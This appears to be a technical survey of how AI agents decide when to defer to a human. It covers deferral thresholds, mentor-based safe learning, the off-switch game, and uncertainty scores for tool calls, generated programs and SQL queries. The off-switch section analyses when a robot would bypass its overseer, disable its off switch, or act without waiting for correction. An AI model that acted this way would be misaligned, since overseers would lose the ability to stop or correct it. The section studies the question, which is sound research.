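The agent should defer on the ticket, even though it is far more uncertain about the hotel. The clerk knows no more about the hotel than the agent does, so asking about it wastes a unit. A rule that defers whenever the agent's risk exceeds 20% gets both decisions wrong, and no single threshold on that risk gets both right. Deferring is worthwhile only if the agent's risk exceeds the clerk's risk plus the ratio of the cost of asking to the loss. That limit is 0.50 for the hotel and 0.03 for the ticket.

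An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses a recovery rate r, the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and a disruption rate d, the share of successful runs that it ruins. If the probability of failure is p, intervening changes the success rate by p·r − (1 − p)·d. This is positive only if

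p > d/(r + d)

An intervention that rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones helps only when a run's probability of failure is above 25%. Predicting failures accurately is therefore not enough to make intervening worthwhile, as experiments on agents have also found.

### Deferring now or later

In a task with many steps, an agent that doesn't defer now can still defer later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) accounts for this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares the value of the model acting now with the value of the doctor acting now, assuming the system makes the better choice at every later step.

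Lin and colleagues describe deferral as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone has to choose the best moment to end a process. Let D(h) be the value of deferring now and h′ the record after one more step by the agent. The value of the best plan is then

V(h) = max( D(h), E[V(h′)] )

and the agent should defer once D(h) is at least as large as the expected value of going on.

In the ticket example, deferring at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3. Suppose the agent can first check the customer's calendar at no cost. The calendar has an 80% chance of settling the date, and if it does, the agent can safely pay. If it doesn't, the agent's risk is 50% and the clerk's is 10%, which keeps their average risks at the original 10% and 2%. The agent then defers, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 + 1 = 11. Checking first has an expected cost of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, compared with 3 for deferring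 at once.

If the check takes long enough to create a 1% chance of losing the last seat, which would also cost 100, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 3.2, and the agent should defer immediately. A small chance of irreversible harm can outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting. Deferring also helps less after the agent has committed, because the clerk can't recover the price of a non-refundable ticket.

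Waiting makes sense only if the later evidence is informative. A calendar entry can settle an uncertain date, but the agent's own uncertainty score may not become more informative until the run is nearly over. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that uncertainty measured partway through long runs predicted the final outcome poorly.

### Learning when to ask

The calculations so far assume the agent knows the risks. In an unfamiliar environment it has to learn them, and it can't safely learn about irreversible mistakes by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this problem without outside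 help.

They add a mentor who, when asked, shows what she would do in the current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that even with a mentor, any algorithm will in general either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. A better guarantee therefore needs further assumptions.

In the 2025 algorithm, an ordinary learning program proposes an action. The agent then searches its stored examples for the most similar state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, copies her action and stores the example. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also asks at random from time to time so that the learning program keeps receiving corrections.

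Plaut and colleagues measure performance by regret, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. An agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven accumulates regret at every later step. For T steps and states described by n numbers, they prove that regret and the number of questions both grow roughly no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

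The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero as T grows. Over a long run, the agent performs almost as well as the mentor while rarely asking. But if the mentor makes poor decisions, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do any better.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- An action that the mentor chose in one state must be nearly as good as her actual choice in a similar state. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
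- The agent must observe the whole state and measure perfectly how far it is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.
- The mentor must be available at every step, and her way of choosing must belong to a known class of policies that a program could learn if no mistake were catastrophic.

Local generalisation is a hard condition for tool calls to meet. Two payments whose account numbers differ by one digit look almost identical as text but go to different people. A usable measure of similarity would have to reflect consequences, as the behavioural distances between states do. The algorithm does have an advantage over scores based on disagreement among samples, because it defers in unfamiliar situations and so can catch a mistake there that every sample shares.

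The guarantee also weakens quickly as states become more complex. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps when n is 1, but about 6,600 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that giving the agent some initial data could reduce the number of questions.

### The off-switch game

An agent might also have reason to bypass the person who is supposed to check it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent that maximises a person's utility would leave her able to stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose utility U the person knows but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

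Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 10 and a 30% chance that U is −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when U is 10 and stops it when U is −20, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once. With a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person's decision carries information about U.

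This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it gives a 99% chance to U being 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a rational person is worth 9.9. Waiting then becomes the worse choice if the person decides wrongly more than about 2% of the time, compared with 46% in the original example. The game also assumes that asking has no downside. If asking lowered the value of waiting by 1, the more certain robot would act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes disregard a person's decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

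The main objection is that the robot has a reason to defer only while it can learn something from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis, a robot that knows exactly what a person wants has nothing to gain from the person's correction. A robot that is certain but mistaken has no positive incentive to wait for correction either, even though it most needs to be stopped. They conclude that designers have to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The argument for deference therefore depends on calibration, which agents' confidence estimates often lack.

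The person also needs to know something that the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives both sides incomplete information and proves that an AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. If the human observes everything the AI observes, the AI can always defer. A customer who approves a payment after seeing the price but not the travel date tells the agent nothing about whether the date is right. In this game, letting the AI tell the human more doesn't always strengthen its incentive to defer.

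## Prediction tests on single tool calls

Any rule for deferring needs an estimate of how likely the next action is to be wrong. In the simplest test of such an estimate, a model receives one request and a list of functions, and writes a call. The call is given an uncertainty score and checked against a reference answer. Because there are no earlier steps to account for, every call can be labeled right or wrong, which is rarely possible in long runs. Ye and colleagues believe theirs is the first evaluation of uncertainty scores in this setting.

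### Requests, models and labels

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, introduced the benchmark that supplied the requests. Ye and colleagues used 1,000 requests that a model can satisfy with the functions it has:

- 400 come with one function and need one call, such as finding the area of a triangle from its base and height.
- 200 come with several functions and need one call.
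- 200 come with one function and need several calls, such as playing songs by two artists for different lengths of time.
- 200 come with several functions and need several calls.

Another 240 requests are irrelevant to the available function. One is for the area of a triangle when the only function computes body mass index, so the right response is to make no call.

The eight open models had 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. For each request, a model wrote the call under test by always choosing the most likely token. It then wrote ten more calls with the usual randomness, which were used to measure agreement. A parser marked the first call as right if its structure matched the reference. Ye and colleagues left out the 3.4% of outputs that didn't parse, since no program could execute them.

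This labelling is easy because nobody has to execute the calls, but it records only whether a call matches the reference, not what the call would have done. A wrong call that the tool would reject counts the same as one that would go through. According to a judging prompt in *UniACE* (2026) that restates the benchmark's rules, the function name and the number of calls must match exactly, but a model may leave out an optional argument or write a number as a string. A different function that does the same job would still count as wrong. That can't happen in the 600 requests that come with a single function, but an unusual, valid argument value could still be marked wrong there. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded some of the benchmark's requests and added related tools, and they report "critical weaknesses in existing evaluation methodologies".

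### Likelihood compared with agreement

A likelihood score from one call did at least as well as semantic entropy from ten sampled calls. Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over classes of equivalent calls. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight models. Ye and colleagues kept only the irrelevant requests where the model made a call anyway. There were between 37 and 215 of these per model, and all the calls were wrong.

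| Score | 1,000 answerable requests | With irrelevant requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood, summed over all tokens | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, parsed calls | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, identical text | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood, least likely token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood, average per token | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
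| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On the answerable requests, the gap between summed likelihood and semantic entropy with parsed calls may be due to chance. The median lead across the eight models was 0.02 (p = 0.31). With irrelevant requests added, the median lead was 0.04 and statistically significant. In a sample of failures where the model should have declined, *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that models tend to call the function closest in topic and fill in arguments missing from the request.

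Part of the likelihood score's lead on the answerable requests probably comes from length. Requests that need several calls are harder and lead to longer outputs, which is why the number of tokens alone reaches 0.61. Summing over tokens captures this effect, unlike averaging. The two versions were within 0.02 of each other on each of the four kinds of request, but the averaged version fell to 0.71 on the mixture. The mixture is the more realistic test, because an agent would normally apply one threshold to all its calls.

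### Grouping parsed calls

For the parsed version of semantic entropy, Ye and colleagues sorted the ten samples into classes using the structural test, which ignores argument order. They then added up the model's probabilities for the samples in each class, rescaled the totals to sum to 1, and computed the entropy.

Parsing raised the median AUROC on nine of the ten sets of requests that Ye and colleagues tried, but the gain was statistically significant on only one. Choosing the wrong kind of equivalence had a larger effect. In a check limited to Qwen2.5-7B and the answerable requests, grouping calls by textual entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping by identical text, and added hours of processing. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that two calls are equivalent if they name the same functions with equivalent arguments, which has little to do with whether one text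 implies the other.

Once the calls were grouped into classes, the choice of formula made little difference. Discrete semantic entropy and the share of the largest class both scored 0.74 on the answerable requests. Neither needs token probabilities, so both would work with the leading commercial models whose providers withhold them. Ye and colleagues didn't test any of these models, and their results may not hold for much stronger models.

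### Why sampling adds little

The models gave the tokens they wrote an average probability of 0.97 on the answerable requests, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 classes for tool calls and 6.4 for the questions. The list of functions and the fixed format of a tool call leave a model with few choices.

In one example, a user asks for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. Qwen2.5-7B added the argument year=1882, which the function doesn't accept. The model gave that token a probability somewhat below 1, but all the samples repeated the mistake and differed only in punctuation. In such a case, semantic entropy with parsed calls is zero, while the likelihood score still reflects the token's lower probability.

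For example, if a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all contain it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the entropy is then zero. The likelihood score always includes about 0.11 (−ln 0.9) for that token.

Raising the temperature or drawing more samples makes agreement more sensitive. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over the candidate tokens. If the wrong token has a single alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the wrong token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.81, and the chance that ten samples all contain it falls to about 12%. With thirty samples at the original temperature, that chance is about 4%.

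In Ye and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 1.5 raised the AUROC of semantic entropy with parsed calls from 0.74 to 0.78 on the answerable requests, and using thirty samples raised it to 0.77. These results match or slightly exceed the plain likelihood score's 0.76, but they require ten or thirty times the computation. A temperature of 2 eliminated the gain, and forty samples did no better than thirty. When the irrelevant requests were included, semantic entropy scored below the plain likelihood score at every setting.

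### Leaving out tokens that don't matter

The likelihood score has the opposite weakness, since it also counts uncertainty about tokens that don't affect what the call does. In the Rodin example, the model split its probability between two kinds of quotation mark. Suppose a quotation mark has a probability of 0.6, an argument's value has 0.9, and every other token has 1. The summed score is 0.62, and 0.51 of that comes from the quotation mark.

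Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a rule-based program that keeps only the tokens that determine whether to make a call, which function to name, which arguments to include and with what values, and how many calls and arguments to write. It drops the equals signs and the rest of a function's name once the beginning identifies the function. This lowers the score in the example above to 0.11. The program's only input is the call, so the reference answer can't leak into the score.

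The average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the improvement wasn't consistent across models, and the median difference was zero. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.147 to 0.091 when Ye and colleagues treated the score as a probability of being right.

### Declining the least certain calls

An engineer can't tell from an AUROC of 0.78 how many mistakes a threshold would prevent. Ye and colleagues also measured accuracy after declining the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty over meaningful tokens.

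| Requests | Accuracy of all calls | Accuracy after declining 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | just under 92% | 96% |
| Several functions, one call | 90% | 95% |
| One function, several calls | 84% | 90% |
| Several functions, several calls | 79% | 86% |

On the two mixtures that included irrelevant requests, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, from 75% to 85% and from 80% to 90%.

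These gains take a lot of a helper's time. In the hardest group, 21 of every 100 calls are wrong. After the agent declines 30, about 10 of the remaining 70 are wrong, so the declined calls include about 11 mistakes and 19 correct calls. Even if the helper never errs, this policy is worthwhile only when a mistake is at least 2.7 times as bad as a request for help. In the easiest group, where roughly 25 of the 30 declined calls were correct, a mistake has to be nearly six times as bad.

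Semantic entropy did better by this measure than its AUROC suggests. When computed on parsed calls, it achieved 43% of the reduction in errors that a perfect ranking would give, averaged over thresholds that decline up to 30% of calls. The plain likelihood score achieved 40%, and the meaningful-token version achieved 44%.

### A trained filter

An engineer can also train a classifier on several scores at once. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (*The "I Don't Know" Filter*, 2026) sample two to five calls for each request and measure how much they vary in their text, their token probabilities and the model's internal state. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines these measurements into one uncertainty estimate. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the call with "I don't know".

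They judge the result by a score that penalises wrong calls:

(C − I) / N

The score is (C − I)/N, where C is the number of right calls, I is the number of wrong calls and N is the total. An "I don't know" counts as zero. An agent that gets 70 of 100 requests right and 30 wrong scores 0.40. If a filter withholds 20 of the wrong calls and 10 of the right ones, the score becomes (60 − 10)/100, or 0.50. Broecker and colleagues also count a request as right only if every repeated call is right, so inconsistency lowers the score.

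With Llama-3.2-3B as the agent, the filter raised the score from 0.34 to 0.54 on 10,000 requests from a separate dataset, APIGen. Variation in the text alone gave 0.45, adding token probabilities raised it to 0.53, and the internal state added only 0.01. On the Berkeley requests that need several functions and several calls, the full filter raised the score from 0.32 to 0.49. The APIGen result is more convincing because Broecker and colleagues trained the filter on rewordings of Berkeley requests, with the same functions and answers, and then tested it on the originals.

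The filter tended to make two kinds of mistake. It let through calls that were wrong in the same way every time. For example, a model that was asked to average a list of decimal numbers called the function for whole numbers in all five samples. The filter also blocked calls that differed only in harmless ways, such as 3x^2 in one call and 3*x^2 in another. Parsing the calls wouldn't remove that false alarm, because the two formulas are different strings inside the same argument. The system would need a rule that recognises equivalent formulas.

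### Detectors that read the model's activations

Some detectors avoid repeated sampling by reading activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) convert the activations at each layer into text, as if the model had stopped there, and measure how similar each text is to the final call. They hypothesize that a call that takes shape gradually over the later layers is more reliable than one that changes drastically in the last few. A classifier combines these similarities with the likelihood of the call, excluding formatting tokens.

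They trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested it on 750 more, giving the agent 1 point for executing a right call, nothing for declining, and a penalty for executing a wrong one. With a penalty of 9 points, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. At that penalty, Llama3-8B lost an average of 0.32 points per request when it relied on its raw likelihood, worse than never acting, and gained 0.02 with the classifier. At a penalty of one-ninth of a point, it gained 0.35 with the raw likelihood and 0.36 with the classifier. The classifier therefore helped most when the penalty was high, but mainly by stopping the agent from acting. For tools absent from the training data, the version that had done best scored slightly below zero at the high penalty on all three models.

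Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, train a small neural network to separate right calls from wrong ones using only last-layer activations. Its inputs are the activations at the start of the function's name, the average over the arguments, and the activations at the closing bracket. The labels again come from matching each call against a reference call, and the calls cover areas such as personal finance and health calculations.

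| Model | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy if every call is accepted | Wrong calls caught by the detector | Wrong calls caught by three samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen-7B, the detector was less accurate than a rule that accepts every call, and about two-thirds of the calls it flagged were right. Healy and colleagues say that their method catches more errors than comparing three samples, but they base this on figures that average over right and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, comparing samples caught more for two of the three models, and it raised almost no false alarms. This comparison is rough because, judging by the reported accuracies, the sampling tests on Llama and Qwen had a smaller share of wrong calls. Healy and colleagues also didn't test a likelihood score,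 which takes as little compute as their method and was the strongest simple method in Ye and colleagues' tests. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared internal signals with token probabilities and found that the internal signals worked better, but it tested whole runs on coding tasks.

### Entropy over the legal actions

An agent with a fixed set of tools has few possible next actions, so a system can compute entropy over those actions instead of over tokens. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* for the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent can call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. They took the probability that the model starts a tool call, divided it among the tools according to the probabilities of their names, and assigned the rest to replying.

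Suppose the model starts a call with probability 0.9, and then names the order lookup with probability 0.8 or the cancellation tool with probability 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.72 for the lookup, 0.18 for the cancellation and 0.10 for making no call, which gives an entropy of 0.78. The maximum entropy for 17 actions is ln 17, or 2.83. Computing the entropy this way needs no sampling, and the result isn't affected by the wording of the model's reasoning or the format of the call.

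Xu and colleagues used the measure to study how an agent reacts to faulty tool results, not to predict whether its calls are right. When the results were sound, their model, Qwen3-8B, was almost certain of its next action, with a median entropy of about 0.005 over 53 tasks. They then replaced the result of an order lookup with an error message. In 22 of the tasks, entropy before the change had been high enough to fall noticeably, and in 15 of those it dropped below 0.01. The most likely action also changed in 15 of the 22. Low entropy after a failed lookup doesn't distinguish a sensible retry from a premature conclusion.

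The list of actions also leaves out the arguments. When Xu and colleagues replaced the payment method in an order record with one that didn't belong to the customer, the most likely action stayed the same in all 16 tasks where the entropy could have fallen. The list has the same entry for charging the right card or the wrong one, so a system that uses this score before payments needs a second score for the arguments.

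## Experiments that run candidate programs and queries

An agent that writes a program or a database query can often run it before relying on the result. Running it is useful because likelihood scores, which did well on short tool calls, do badly on programs. In Sharma and David's *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), the programs averaged about 200 tokens. Many of those tokens, such as variable names, don't affect what a program does. The system can run the programs to compare what they do.

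### The procedure

1. Sample K programs for the same request.
2. Run all of them on the same N inputs, in an isolated environment and with a time limit.
3. Record each program's results in order, including the type of any error. This list is the program's execution signature.
4. Put programs with identical signatures in one group.
5. Compute H, the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the K programs as its probability.
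6. If H is above the deferral threshold, return nothing and defer. Otherwise, return a program from the largest group.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The system samples five programs and runs them on three lists:

| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5, 4] | [7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sorts the list and takes the second number from the end | 2 | 5 | index error |
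| B sorts from high to low and takes the second number | 2 | 5 | index error |
| C removes duplicates, then does the same as A | 2 | 4 | index error |
| D deletes the largest number and takes the largest of the rest | 2 | 5 | value error |
| E sorts from low to high and takes the second number | 2 | 5 | index error |

A, B and E form one group, while C and D are each alone. The entropy is 0.95. If the system recorded only that a program had failed, D would join the largest group and the entropy would fall to 0.50.

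C differs from A because the request doesn't specify whether repeated numbers count, and asking the user would settle that. E is wrong, and it shares a group with A only because the second number in a list of three is also the second from the end. On [4, 3, 2, 1], A returns 3 and E returns 2, so adding this list to the inputs splits the group and raises the entropy to 1.33. Extra inputs can't lower the entropy because they can split groups but not merge them.

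### Agreement compared with likelihood

Sharma and David tried to avoid choosing inputs by using symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables instead of specific values and records the conditions that lead to each result. A tool called CrossHair then searches for an input on which two programs differ, such as [4, 3, 2, 1] for A and E. If it finds none within ten seconds, the method puts the two programs in the same group, so programs that are hard to analyse appear to agree.

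Sharma and David sampled five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with test cases. On the easy problems, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that its top program passed. When the programs were grouped by textual entailment instead, the correlation was −0.04. The model's probability for its top program, which should rise with correctness, had a correlation of only 0.17. Weighting all samples equally instead of by probability still gave a correlation of −0.51, so this method doesn't need token probabilities either.

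Their score differs from entropy because it adds up −log p for each group without multiplying by p. In one of their examples, three groups have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The score is 7.4, whereas the entropy is about 0.005. The score therefore mostly reflects how many groups there are and how rare the rarest ones are.

They also used the score to decide when to abstain. It separated good programs from bad ones with 81% accuracy, compared with 37% for the model's own probability. They report a false positive rate of 0.01%, but LiveCodeBench had 831 problems, so a single false positive would put the rate above 0.1%. The other shares they report add up to about 99%, which suggests that 0.01 is a proportion and the rate is about 1%.

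*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* reports a similar comparison for seven newer open models. Entropy computed from token probabilities had correlations with correctness between −0.43 and 0.27, while entropy over groups of programs that gave the same outputs on generated tests had correlations between −0.60 and −0.74. Running the programs also worked better than symbolic execution, which often ran out of time or explored invalid inputs, such as lists of negative length. Neither comparison included a likelihood score limited to the tokens that matter, the version that did best on tool calls.

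### Measuring how far apart the groups are

Entropy treats two programs that differ on one input in ten the same as two that differ on every input. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore measure the distance between groups. For each input, the distance is 0 if both programs return the same value and 1 if the values differ or only one program fails. If both fail, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type, because identical errors can have different causes. The distance d between two groups is the average over all inputs. The uncertainty of the program that the user would receive is

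U = Σ pᵢ · d(i, c)

where c is that program's group and the sum runs over the other groups.

In the example above, the distance from A's group to C is (0 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.53, and the distance to D is (0 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.27. If the system returns A, then U is 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.16. If C and D returned different values from A on every input, U would be 0.40, but the entropy would still be 0.95.

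He and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench with ten programs and ten inputs per problem. For four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.84. Semantic entropy with a language model judging which programs were equivalent scored 0.61 to 0.69. DiffTrust, a method that runs the programs but records only whether their outputs differ, scored 0.53 to 0.69. The main comparison doesn't include a likelihood score. It also doesn't include ordinary entropy over the same execution groups, so some of the gain over semantic entropy may come from running the programs and not from the distances.

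The method takes little compute. Three programs and three inputs still gave an AUROC of 0.78 with GPT-4o-mini, and going from ten inputs to 1,000 brought no measurable gain. The source of the inputs mattered more. He and colleagues normally altered the benchmark's test inputs, which an agent wouldn't have for a new request. When they generated inputs from the function's parameter types alone, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

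### When wrong programs agree

All of these scores rely on the assumption that correct programs agree while wrong ones scatter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, state it as a theorem. Suppose a system samples n programs and, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, enough of them are correct. Suppose also that any two wrong programs give the same output on a single test with a probability of at most p, where p is below 1. Given enough tests, the largest group contains only correct programs with a probability of at least

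1 − δ − n² · p^T

where T is the number of tests. If n is 10 and p is 0.5, the last term is about 0.10 for ten tests and 0.0001 for twenty.

The weak point is p^T, which is valid only if each test gives two wrong programs an independent chance to differ. Two programs based on the same misreading of the request may agree on every test, and then more tests don't help.

Such shared errors are common. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation* describes an experiment that grouped six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem by their outputs on the full set of hidden tests. Among problems where at least three of the six were wrong, five or more made the same error in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. Weak inputs can't easily explain this, since the hidden tests are thorough. One task was to count the removals from the end of a list needed to collect every integer from 1 to k. Three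 Qwen3-8B programs used different code but all counted only the numbers between 1 and k, so the entropy was zero.

Correct programs can also produce different results. BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, has tasks that involve randomness, side effects or several acceptable outputs. On this benchmark, He and colleagues grouped programs by which conditions of the specification their results satisfied, instead of by exact output, but the AUROC was still only 0.67.

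*CodeChemist* (2025) also groups programs by the similarity of their syntax trees and treats the model as uncertain if there are too many groups. This makes it harder for wrong programs to look unanimous when weak test inputs happen to give them the same outputs, but it also makes the model look less certain when it writes correct programs in different styles.

### Pooling samples from two models

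Different models often make different mistakes. When the researchers behind the ensemble method drew three of the six programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with such a large wrong group fell to 6%. The entropy of the pooled samples has two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy of the two models + JSD

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the models' distributions over groups differ. If each model's programs all fall in one group, but the group differs between models, each model's own entropy is zero and the pooled entropy is 0.69.

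With a threshold that accepts 5% of failing programs, entropy from Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of passing programs. Pooling with GLM4-9B raised this to 72%. Grouping by textual entailment accepted 5% of passing programs, no better than chance. The benefit of pooling varies. Entropy from GLM4-9B alone had a correlation of −0.737 with correctness, and pooling moved it only to −0.740. Pooling gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave −0.71, a stronger correlation than either model gave alone, but pooling gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model gave no improvement.

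*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* also uses the pooled score to defer to a stronger model. Two smaller models each write five programs and revise them using the problem's public tests. If enough programs pass those tests and those that pass agree, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it passes the problem to Qwen3-Coder-485B. The smaller models kept 70% of the problems and solved 92% of those. The system's overall accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 87.7% for a method that used the large model throughout, and it used 65% less computation. When the system used only agreement to decide which problems to keep, accuracy on them dropped to 74%.

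Li and colleagues had earlier combined agreement with the number of generated checks a program passes and the probability the model assigns to it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a strict threshold eliminated wrong answers but cut the share of solvable problems that the system solved from 93% to 44%. With a looser threshold, 90% of the answers were right and the system still solved 91% of the solvable problems.

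### Queries compared by the rows they return

For database queries, the returned rows serve as the signature. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) runs its candidate queries and uses the largest group's share as a confidence score. If the score is high, it returns a query from that group. If not, a language model compares candidates from the largest groups. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) compares seven ways of scoring such queries, and agreement was the strongest of those that don't need token probabilities, according to Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*

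Venkat and Anjali tested agreement as a rule for withholding answers in a product their company sells. GPT-5.1 answered each question from BIRD and the easier Spider collection five times. The user would see the first answer, and the score was the share of the five results that matched it.

| Matching results out of five | What the system does | Spider: right | Spider: wrong | BIRD: right | BIRD: wrong |
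|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | shows the answer | 849 | 40 | 970 | 107 |
| 3 | shows it with a warning | 27 | 7 | 95 | 35 |
| 1 or 2, or no result | withholds it | 34 | 26 | 110 | 107 |

On Spider, 40 of the 73 wrong answers passed without a warning. Agreement still ranked answers better (AUROC 0.75) than the company's original score, a weighted set of checks (0.57). Another language model judged which answers were right, and people checked only ten of its judgments. When Venkat and Anjali instead counted an answer as right only if its results were identical to the reference, the AUROC of agreement fell to 0.65.

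They illustrate how all the samples can be wrong together. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts rows whose location column names the state, and it returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs without an error, and sampling again would probably give the same number. A second model may catch some mistakes of this kind. On Spider, using one answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break ties in the agreement score raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. But two models given the same misleading column can both choose it.

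Entropy doesn't account for whether the program the user receives belongs to the largest group, but correcting for this made little difference in practice. In Venkat and Anjali's tests, replacing entropy with a measure of agreement with the answer shown changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. He et al. gained a similarly small amount by measuring distances from the returned program instead of between all pairs.

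Sampling used about 171,000 input tokens and took a median of 18 seconds per BIRD question. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes agreement between results as a strong signal, but one that adds delay and requires a safe place to run the queries.

### Databases that hide differences

Many queries with different meanings return the same result on a weak test database. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries return the same result on the benchmark's own database. When the queries were run on a suite of databases designed to expose differences in meaning, only 3 pairs still matched on every database.

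They also measured how this affects abstention. Four models each wrote 50 queries for each of 508 questions, and the system answered only if the largest group was big enough. They chose the threshold so that the system would answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly. Every model met that target or came very close when its answers were judged on the original database, but the error rates were between 13% and 20% when the same answers were judged on the suite. Two SQL experts, who couldn't see either verdict, put the rate at 20% for one model and 17% for another.

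The stricter test suite also makes errors. The experts found that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong. An AI reviewer attributed most of the other rejections to ambiguous questions, faulty reference queries and unrealistic test data.

When the suite was used to form groups and set the threshold, the system returned the same query as before in 97% of cases, but for three of the four models it answered 14 to 17 percentage points fewer questions. In all 16 comparisons, agreement scores looked better when the database that formed the groups also decided which answers were right, so a fair test of an agreement score needs labels from a separate source. Under the experts' labels, forming groups with the suite raised the AUROC by 0.07 for one model and by 0.015 for the other, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

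### Running an action before deciding on it

Venkat and Anjali could run five queries per question because their system gave the model read-only access. An agent can safely try an action before deciding on it if the trial changes nothing that matters or the system can undo every change. Reading data is usually safe, although a query can overload a database or copy private records into the model's input. Some requests that look like reads, such as opening an unsubscribe link, also change something.

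For actions that change files or a database, the system can give each candidate its own copy, starting from the same state, and compare the copies after the run. The copies mustn't contain working passwords for outside services, or a trial could email real customers. Some commands offer a dry run, which lists the intended changes without making them, but the list covers only the effects the tool's developers chose to include. Many databases can run commands in a transaction and then roll it back, which cancels the changes to the database but can't recall an email that a command caused another service to send.

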